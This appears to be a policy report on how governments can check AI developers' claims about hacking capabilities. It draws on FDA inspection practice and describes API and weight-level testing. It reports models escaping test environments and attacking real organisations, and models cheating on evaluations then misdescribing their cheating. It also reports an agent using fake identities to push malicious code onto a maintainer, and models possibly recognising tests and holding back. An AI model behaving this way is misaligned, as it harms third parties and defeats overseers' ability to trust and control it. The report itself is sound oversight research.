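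The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their models had attacked real organisations. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had admitted that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. These incidents were themselves evidence of what the models could do.

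Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the attacks. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech the same day, Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, among other subjects. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

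The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had reported this problem in the Astra card.

The question about the number of incidents addresses the problem that Dye described. When a company chooses what to disclose, outsiders can't tell whether it has reported every escape or only the ones that were likely to come out anyway. If it has to state a number, it can't leave out an incident without risking a fine for a misleading answer. Even an honest count would be too low if the company had missed some incidents.

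A formal reply is still the company's own account. Uuk summarised an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should learn to verify claims about test results and computing use.

The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Lawyers had questioned whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could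 still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

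## How drug regulators inspect a company's data

Drug regulators also depend on the seller's own tests. To get permission to sell a medicine, a pharmaceutical company designs, runs and reports the trials itself, or pays a contractor to do it. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require companies to run these trials in a way that outsiders can check, but rarely repeat them.

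Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it has to send the FDA a protocol, the written plan for who can take part, what they will receive and what the doctors will measure. After the trial, the company gives the FDA data on individual patients as well as the averages, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors can then visit the hospital and compare the submitted data with the source records (the original notes, laboratory printouts and consent forms). But companies that test a drug only abroad don't have to notify the FDA beforehand, and neither do many makers of generic drugs.

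### Inspecting a trial site

An application for a new brand-name drug can include results from hundreds of trial sites, each run by a doctor. The FDA aims to plan its review, including which sites to inspect, within 45 days of receiving the application. A selection tool ranks the doctors on 23 risk attributes, such as how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug seemed to work, how many patients died or had severe side effects, and whether anyone has complained. Staff then usually choose three to five doctors to inspect, according to GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024).

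At the site, the inspector reads the enrolment records and consent forms, checks the trial data against the patients' records, and asks the doctor and staff how they followed the protocol. Inspectors who think they have found significant violations list them on a Form 483, which they can give to the site at the end of the visit. FDA reviewers then read the full inspection report and choose one of three classifications. "No action indicated" means any problems were insignificant, "voluntary action indicated" means the FDA leaves the site to correct its own problems, and "official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for the FDA to act.

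The FDA can send the doctor a warning letter or begin proceedings to disqualify them from research. It sent one such letter to a doctor who had enrolled ineligible patients and given doses outside the required schedule. Reviewers can also exclude a site's data from the analysis, even if nobody there broke a rule.

Only 3% of inspections between fiscal years 2012 and 2020 received the most serious classification. Some inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that the problems they found, such as failures to follow the protocol, hadn't led to more serious classifications. The protocol's wording matters because a doctor who applies a vague protocol inconsistently may not have violated it.

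The FDA inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites from fiscal year 2000 to 2005, according to *OIG Releases Report of FDA's Oversight of Clinical Trials*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The current share is unknown because the FDA has no complete list of sites. The FDA has inspected a larger share of sites for some prominent products. Demasi (2022) reported in *BMJ investigation* that the FDA inspected 9 of the 153 sites in Pfizer's covid vaccine trial before licensing the vaccine. It also inspected 10 of 99 sites for Moderna's vaccine and 5 of 73 for the antiviral drug remdesivir.

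A few visits can catch widespread fraud but will usually miss isolated fraud. If staff have falsified data at 30 of a trial's 100 sites, visits to four randomly chosen sites have a 77% chance of including at least one of the 30. If staff have falsified data at only three, the chance falls to 12%. The FDA's ranking should do better than random choice, but only if the falsified results look unusual.

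### Inspecting a factory

Factories are easier to keep track of than trial sites because they have to register. In January 2024 the FDA listed 4,743 drug factories, 2,763 of them outside the United States. Staff rank the factories by risk each year, and inspectors visit as many of the priority ones as they can. They made 1,065 inspections of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019, partly because the FDA was short of inspectors, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024).

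Inspectors may also visit a factory before the FDA approves a new drug, to check that the application's manufacturing records are authentic and that the factory can make the drug as described. Other visits follow a complaint or reports of harm. In a routine inspection, inspectors examine the factory's general controls, including those for raw materials, equipment, packaging and the laboratory. The FDA uses the same three classifications as for trial sites, and 13% of factory inspections in 2019 received the most serious one.

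A warning letter to a factory is only advisory, but the FDA can follow it by refusing to approve the drug or putting the factory on import alert. An import alert is a notice to FDA staff that they have enough evidence to detain the factory's products at the border.

### Ranbaxy and GVK Biosciences

On 13 May 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted selling substandard drugs from two Indian factories and making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims.

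The investigation began when Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, contacted the FDA. He later sued the company as a whistleblower. The court unsealed his lawsuit on the day the company pleaded guilty (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*).

Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which show whether a drug deteriorates in storage. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It had run others within a few days of each other, although they were supposed to be months apart. Someone who read only the company's reports would have seen a normal series of tests. To discover the real dates, the FDA needed the laboratory's own records or someone who knew what was in them.

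Inspectors themselves found the falsification at GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that ran studies for makers of generic drugs. French officials visited its Hyderabad site in May 2014 and found manipulated electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2015) reports that the manipulation had gone on for at least five years. During that time, European regulators had approved medicines on the basis of GVK's studies, apparently without noticing anything wrong in the documents.

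In January 2015 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended suspending about 700 medicines, and confirmed the recommendation in May after some of the companies asked it to reconsider. The 700 included different forms and strengths of the same drug. About 300 others stayed on the market because their makers had enough data from elsewhere, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *GVK Biosciences*. The EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

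Staff at GVK falsified heart traces, which help show whether a volunteer is healthy but not whether a generic drug reaches the blood in the same way as the original. They could still have measured the drug honestly, but the EMA decided that systematic manipulation by several members of staff over several years cast doubt on the site's trials in general. An official who finds that an AI company has altered one test log should similarly ask what else the same people handled.

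### Announced and unannounced visits

American factories usually get no warning of an inspection, but foreign ones may get up to 12 weeks, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *In the Spotlight*. That is enough time to clean up a factory or forge missing records. In January 2014, FDA inspectors planned a surprise Monday visit to a factory in northern India. They suspected that its managers knew, so they went on Sunday instead and found dozens of workers backdating documents in the quality-control laboratory (Eban, New York Times, quoted on the blog Chemjobber, 2019).

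That visit shows what an announced inspection can miss, but one case can't show how often this happens. The FDA said in May 2025 that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign companies had time to prepare. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of advance notice, because foreign factories may be worse on average, or the FDA may choose riskier ones to visit.

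The FDA has been running a pilot in India and China since March 2022 that allows a better comparison. Some factories get at least eight weeks' notice, while others get 72 hours or less, sometimes less than one hour. By May 2024 the FDA had begun 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It plans about 250 inspections of each type and expects the work to take several years. In January 2025 it was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

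In May 2025, without waiting for the pilot's final results, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories and that inspectors would have to refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. It gave few details of how it would expand the visits, according to RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections*. Anonymous officials quoted in Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) said that staff cuts had made it harder for inspection teams to keep up. Surprise visits also need more staff, because the FDA sends two inspectors for safety where it would usually send one. Some trips are wasted, as when one team in the pilot arrived to find that the company had gone out of business.

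### What inspectors can do remotely

When the pandemic stopped most visits in March 2020, the FDA began asking factories for many more records. Records requests work well for narrow questions that a company is legally required to answer. After finding poisonous methanol in hand sanitisers, the FDA sent about 700 requests to check whether manufacturers were doing the required tests. In fiscal year 2024, records requests led to more than 60% of the quality-related additions to the import alert list, according to RAPS's *FDA's drug quality report notes significant uptick*. Among makers of non-sterile active ingredients, the most likely reason for being added was failing to reply.

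Some inspectors told GAO that a site has time to edit or create documents before sending them. Video doesn't fully solve this problem, because the company controls the camera. The FDA can require a factory to hand over records, but it can't require a video tour. If staff refuse to point the camera at a machine, the FDA can't punish them as it could for obstructing an inspector in person. New guidance in June 2025 kept the distinction between mandatory and voluntary remote checks, according to Mondaq.

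The FDA held only nine of these interactive remote evaluations from fiscal year 2021 to 2023. All concerned products waiting for approval or emergency authorisation, so the companies had a reason to cooperate. Most governments that deal with AI developers have about as much power over them as the FDA has over a company during a video tour.

### Accepting another regulator's inspections

A regulator can also avoid a trip by using another country's inspection report. The FDA did this almost 200 times in fiscal year 2023, using European regulators' reports on factories in their own countries. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections, but they never fully carried out the agreement. They revised it in 2017, after each side had examined how the other works.

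The FDA started by observing the audits that EU countries carry out on each other's inspectorates. At the first one, auditors from Britain and Norway examined Sweden's inspectorate (RAPS, 2017). The audits use 78 indicators, and FDA staff also watched each country's inspectors at work in a drug factory (Abram and Abdoo, *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*). The FDA then assessed each inspectorate itself, reading conflict-of-interest policies, training records, written procedures and samples of past inspection reports (FDA, *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, 2023).

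The FDA accepted the EU countries in stages, from November 2017 to July 2019. The EU assessed the FDA as a single agency and confirmed in June 2017 that it had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect factories to an equivalent standard. Since October 2025, EU countries have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, case by case, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

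The FDA and European regulators can still inspect any factory themselves. Their agreement mainly covers routine inspections, so the FDA doesn't automatically accept a European report in place of its own visit before approving a drug. The agreement also doesn't yet cover human vaccines. Reports from regulators the FDA hasn't assessed take more work to use, and one was only three pages long and had too little detail. An official who receives an ally's AI test results likewise needs to know how the ally's testers work.

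### Applying these methods to an AI developer

The equivalent of a protocol is a test plan that the developer sends to the government before testing begins. It should specify the details that a good system card reports, including the checkpoint and the result that would count as dangerous. Developers can cheat more easily than drug companies. A clinical trial takes months and involves many outside doctors and patients, so a company would struggle to run one secretly and write the protocol afterwards, but a developer could run a hacking test overnight, see the score and send the plan the next morning. The government can reduce this risk by adding some tasks after the plan arrives.

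After the tests, the developer should hand over the complete log of every run, just as a drug company hands over data on individual patients. If the plan gives each run a number, officials can see whether any are missing. They can recalculate the score and look for signs of tampering, such as the same log under two numbers. They can also compare the logs with records that the testing team doesn't control, such as the job history of the computers that ran the model. If the developer reported 200 runs but the job history shows 900, officials should ask about the other 700.

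Officials can check a sample of the logs against these records, provided they choose the sample themselves after the developer has handed everything over. If the developer altered 20 of 200 logs, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one altered log. If it altered only two, the chance is 19%.

Unlike drug inspectors, AI testers can also repeat part of the experiment. Officials could pick 20 tasks at random and watch the developer run each one again with the same checkpoint and settings. A different result on one task means little, because a model's success varies by chance. Suppose the developer reported a 5% success rate. If that rate is correct, the 20 reruns would produce two or more successes about 26% of the time, but five or more only about 0.3% of the time.

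Officials can learn things that nobody wrote down by interviewing the engineers separately and asking how many versions of the test they tried, who chose the final prompts and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. Staff also need a way to contact the government themselves, as Thakur did. The FDA receives 600 to 800 reports a year of possible misconduct or rule-breaking in clinical research, mostly from ethics boards that have to report it. A foreign ministry can publish an address for such reports, but it can do little to stop an American engineer from being fired or sued for using it.

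### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug stays largely the same after approval, and its maker has to apply to the FDA to make significant changes. So an inspector's findings about the trials can remain useful for years. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in less than three months. A government that inspected an AI developer's data would have to finish within weeks for its findings to be much use.

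Drug regulators can also keep a product off the market. The FDA can act against any company that delays or limits an inspection, so a factory owner in India who wants American customers has a strong reason to let FDA inspectors in. The European Commission has a similar power over AI models sold in the EU, but AISI and most governments do not have it. If a developer refuses to give them its logs, they can record the refusal and give the developer's results less weight.

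The biggest difference is that drug regulators largely agree on how to test a drug. For most generic drugs, for example, the study has to show that the amount reaching the blood is within a standard FDA range of the original's. If inspectors confirm that the company ran the study properly and reported it honestly, regulators know what the result means. No hacking test has a comparable standard for showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. Inspectors could confirm that a low score was genuine, but the model may have scored low because the developer's prompts and tools didn't bring out its full ability. To find out whether the model can do better, the government needs to run tests with its own prompts and tools.

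## Testing the model through an API

With API access, government staff can try their own tasks, prompts and tools on a model that stays on the developer's computers. The main public example is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan, so other governments may not be able to do everything it does.

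### Agreeing the terms

The government and the developer first need to agree on which checkpoint the developer will run, ideally the one it plans to release. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic gave its partners the newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's first results, from April 2026, may therefore have described a weaker model than the one the partners were using.

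Testing earlier checkpoints is still worthwhile because it gives the developer time to fix its safeguards before release. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

The two sides also need to agree on which safeguards are active during testing. Testers need a model with as few safeguards as possible to measure what it can do, and the finished product to measure how well customers are kept away from a dangerous ability. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but Fable, the version on general sale, blocks some of the work that Mythos does for vetted users. Tests of Fable alone would therefore understate the model's ability.

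Even a filter that rarely blocks anything can make a model look much less capable on a long test. Suppose a model would complete a 100-action attack half the time without a filter, and the filter blocks 1% of actions at random. If a single block ends the attempt, only 37% of attempts avoid a block, and the measured success rate falls from 50% to 18%. Testers should ask the developer to mark every response that a safeguard blocked or changed, so that they can count those attempts separately.

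AISI can have developers' filters against hacking switched off because it is a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* (August 2026). The model may still refuse because of its training, and its tools may break. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found both problems in a review of 6,390 test transcripts. Testers who score such runs as ordinary failures will underestimate what the model can do.

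Developers also limit how fast a customer can use a model, and a low limit can make a thorough test impossible in the time available. For example, a government might want to give a model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at a network simulation, with up to 100 million tokens each. If every attempt used the maximum, the tests would need 18.5 billion tokens. That would take about 13 days at a million tokens a minute, but more than four months at 100,000 a minute.

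The computing itself can be fairly cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, the 350 attempts at the shorter tasks would cost $3,500, although a more expensive model could make the total several times higher.

### Setting the tasks and reading the transcripts

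A model may have seen a published task, or the software flaw behind it, during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company had this concern about its own results, so it also tested GPT-6 Astra on flaws from the previous three months. A government can go further by writing tasks that it never publishes.

Many of AISI's private tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to link dozens of steps. To relate the scores to human skill, AISI timed experts on more than a third of its shorter tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

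Someone has to confirm that each task is solvable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports a case in which a configuration error had made a task impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's own test systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. A government can catch many such errors by having a person solve the task first, or by trying it on a downloadable model that runs on the government's own computers.

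Testers also need to check how a model found the flag. Every model that AISI monitored for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that weren't part of the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates could be higher because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

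Testers can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI asked models about actions it had classified as cheating, the models described those actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing scores. To the best of their knowledge, no model cheated successfully in the results they have reported.

### The April tests of Mythos Preview

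Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the AI Security Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each.

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps with the same token limit and number of attempts.

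Mythos Preview's results varied widely around the average of 22 steps. It completed three attempts, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in total. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

AISI named the lack of "active defenders and defensive tooling" in its ranges and the computing budget as limits of this result. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and the testers wrote, "we expect performance improvements would continue beyond that".

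### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers measure and the best performance someone with a given amount of money, time and skill could get from the same model. Nobody knows that best performance in advance, so testers can measure only part of the gap, by improving their methods and seeing how much the score rises.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured how much the computing budget affects test results. The institute estimated the length of hacking tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. When AISI described the task collection in May, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation. But a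 government that used the smaller budget would clearly have underestimated the models by a wide margin.

Too small a token budget would have hidden the models' ability to complete the attack in The Last Ones. None of the models AISI had tested by July could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded Mythos Preview as failing all ten attempts.

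Small computing budgets affect long tasks most, because the computing a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

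Testers can check whether their token budget is large enough by plotting the success rate against tokens used. If the curve has flattened, more computing probably won't raise the success rate with the same prompts and tools. If it is still rising, the score is a lower bound. When AISI tested this with Irregular, a security testing company, each doubling of the institute's token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

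AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next five points would require 100 million tokens and the five after that 200 million, so even a rich government has to limit how many tokens it uses in a test.

Testers can choose a stopping point by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts at $85 each produce three successes, each success costs about $283. The cost per success is high with a tiny budget because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular proposed this measure to estimate whether an attack is affordable. Testers should also try budgets above the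 one with the lowest cost per success, because an attacker who cares more about the target than the cost may spend far more.

Elicitation also includes better prompts, better tools and ways to help the model keep track of a long task. In the experiments with Irregular, AISI gave models a tool that condensed their earlier work, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Testers should develop these aids on practice tasks and save the real test tasks for the final runs. Otherwise they may write hints about the test tasks into the prompt without noticing.

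### Repeating and comparing

Testers need to repeat each task, since ten straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 26%. The number of repeats can vary by task. AISI has released a tool that keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough.

Testing a new model under the same conditions as earlier ones makes the comparison fair but can keep the new model from performing at its best, so a government needs a separate set of runs for each purpose. For its long-term comparisons, the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simple set-up with only 2.5 million tokens per task, and warns that this understates what models can do. Test conditions need to match closely in such comparisons because "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", as AISI noted in a report on a joint exercise with other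 governments in 2025.

The British and American institutes published a comparison of this kind in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had finished it six and seven times.

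The testers had disabled the safeguards around the American models, which could have given those models an unfair advantage. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain the difference.

Which model performs better can depend on whether the models get equal tokens or equal money. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview unusually precise for each token it used. But an agent based on GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money if it had more time, The Decoder reported. A government worried about criminals with little money should compare models at equal cost.

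The choice of tasks can also reverse how two models rank. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task collection.

### How long a failure remains useful

In tests published in April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. By May, a newer checkpoint of the model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and another test, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10. AISI pointed out that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable, so an official who watches only for new model names could miss the change.

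When a model fails at a dangerous task in testing, that result becomes less informative over time. The developer may train the model further, or token prices may fall until attackers can afford budgets that testers considered unrealistic. People also get better at using a model that hasn't changed. None of this weakens a success, which shows that the tested checkpoint could do the task.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. If a company's best model can handle tasks that take an expert four hours but fails at eight-hour tasks, its successor may manage the longer ones within five months. A government could therefore treat a failure as out of date after a set period, perhaps three months. It should test again sooner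 if the developer supplies a new checkpoint, weakens a safeguard or gives customers a larger computing budget.

Tests also go out of date. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The institute has since built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route.

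On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The institute tested all three with their hacking safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what ordinary customers can get the models to do.

This result supports a stronger claim than the April one. The Last Ones contains a route its designers put there for the model to find, whereas the Astra models broke into a better-protected network by routes nobody had planned. An official who cites the result should still check how many runs were not completed and why, because leaving them out could raise the success rate. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so it can't show which is better at hacking.

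### Hidden reasoning and hosting limits

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but the developer may not share all of it with testers. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. Without the reasoning, testers will find it harder to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, misunderstood the rules, or recognised the test and held back.

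Evaluators can't always answer the question, even with full access. The models AISI examined often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about the cheating action. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

The way a company hosts its model can also restrict the tests. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of its hosting set-up, which they did not describe further. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

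### Keeping the questions secret

When a government tests a model through an API, the developer's computers receive every task and everything the model reads while working on it, including files, error messages and the layout of the test network. If the developer keeps these records, they may end up in the training data for its next model, even by accident. A high score by that model on the same tasks would then partly reflect memorization.

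Some tasks also contain secrets. If a task relies on an unpublished software flaw, the company learns that the flaw exists, and anyone who hacks the company or can legally demand its records may learn this too. Questions about a particular weapon or power station could reveal what a security service is worried about.

A government could hide its identity by opening an ordinary customer account, but the model would then have all its safeguards on. The government might also be identified. In April 2026, AISI reported running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated test environment as an experiment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. If an agent did this while using a model through an API, the developer would receive what it found along with the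 rest of the run.

The best protection is an agreement that the developer will not log the tests, keep the data or use it for training. The European Commission can order a company to switch off logging, but most governments have to negotiate and then trust the company to comply. They should therefore not run their most sensitive tasks through the API. A test writer can often replace a secret flaw in real software with a similar one in invented software, which requires the same skill and reveals much less.

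Governments can also look for signs that tasks have leaked if they hold some in reserve and have experts confirm that these are as hard as the ones already in use. If a later model solves 45 of 50 old tasks but only 25 of 50 reserve tasks, it was probably trained on the old ones or something very like them.

### Containing the model during a test

A model tested with its filters off and with internet access can cause problems outside the test. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

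In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mistakes in the test contributed to this. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had a list of the networks they could attack, but nobody had told them how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to allow internet access only when there is a good reason. These changes make tests safer, but if the restrictions are too tight, a model may fail because it lacks a tool that any criminal could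 download.

A government that can't contain a model may also lose the access it needs. After the incident, OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests, Ticong reported.

### Which claims API tests can support

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, which lets them choose the inputs and observe the outputs without seeing how the system works inside. The outputs show directly what the system does, while a document about its training helps only if someone can explain how the training affects its behaviour. Auditors can use the same test on models with very different designs, and repeat it when the developer changes its training methods. The company doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or training data. Auditors can also test the finished product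 as customers will use it, before it goes on sale.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that this kind of access reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. The results apply to the named model only if the developer is actually running it, which testers can't confirm from the outputs alone.

API tests are well suited to checking claims that a model can complete a task, since government staff can write the task themselves and watch the model do it. With enough runs, the tests can also support a claim about the model's success rate on particular tasks with a particular budget. Staff can compare models as long as the older ones are still available. To test a claim about safeguards, the government needs the finished product with its protections on. A single bypass is enough to show that the protections can fail, but if these testers don't find one, others still might.

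Through an API, a government can only partly verify claims about real attacks until the test networks have defenders who respond. It mostly cannot verify a claim about disclosure, because the API gives it access only to the models the company chooses to offer.

API tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But if a skilled team fails to elicit the capability, that may be reassuring about criminals who have to use the same API with less money and face more safeguards. It is much less reassuring about someone who steals the weights, because a thief could train the model specifically for hacking, which testers usually can't do through an API.

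## Testing with the weights or on the developer's premises

Developers can give testers more access than an ordinary API does, including by letting them retrain a model for hacking, as someone who stole it might. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper sorts outside access into three levels. The lowest is black-box access, which an API normally gives. Grey-box access adds some internal access, such as seeing the model's raw reasoning or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. White-box access lets testers examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings.

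Each addition lets a government test something that it couldn't test before.

| What the developer adds | What the government can then test |
|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | Whether the model lacks an ability or only refuses to use it |
| The model's full written reasoning | Whether it failed for lack of skill, because of a practical obstacle, or because it decided not to try |
| Activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | Whether the model carries information that it doesn't write down, such as signs that it has recognised a test |
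| The right to retrain | Whether someone with the weights could bring out the ability with a given amount of effort |
| Full control of the machine | Whether a result holds when the developer can't watch, limit or change the test |

### Refusals, reasoning and control

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the hacking filters turned off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A developer can also remove the model's own refusals by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse. If that version also fails at a task, refusal is probably not the reason. The different training may also make that version weaker, so testers should first compare both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

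Seeing a model's full reasoning can change what its score means. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the model could break its rules by attacking an outsider's software. They had the complete reasoning of all eight models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero because neither tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. But when GPT-5.5 held off, the main reason it wrote down was a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was outside its task or would do harm. An official who saw only the scores would have treated the two models alike, although GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller.

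What a model says is still weak evidence of what it will do. The same team revisited the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during an AISI test. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, then restarted it in a simulation from just before the attack. The more they added, the more likely the model was to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run. In another experiment, they also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A ministry therefore shouldn't accept a model's answers about its own conduct in place of a test.

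A government that has the weights on its own computers can also keep a model unchanged and test it again a year later, when testers will have better tools and the developer may have stopped offering the model through its API. If the model then completes a task it failed before, the testers know the improvement came from their methods, because the model is the same.

### Retraining as a test

Retraining a model on a small set of worked examples can reduce its refusals, teach it the expected answer format, or overcome a tendency to hold back. If the model still fails after retraining, poor prompts are a much less likely explanation.

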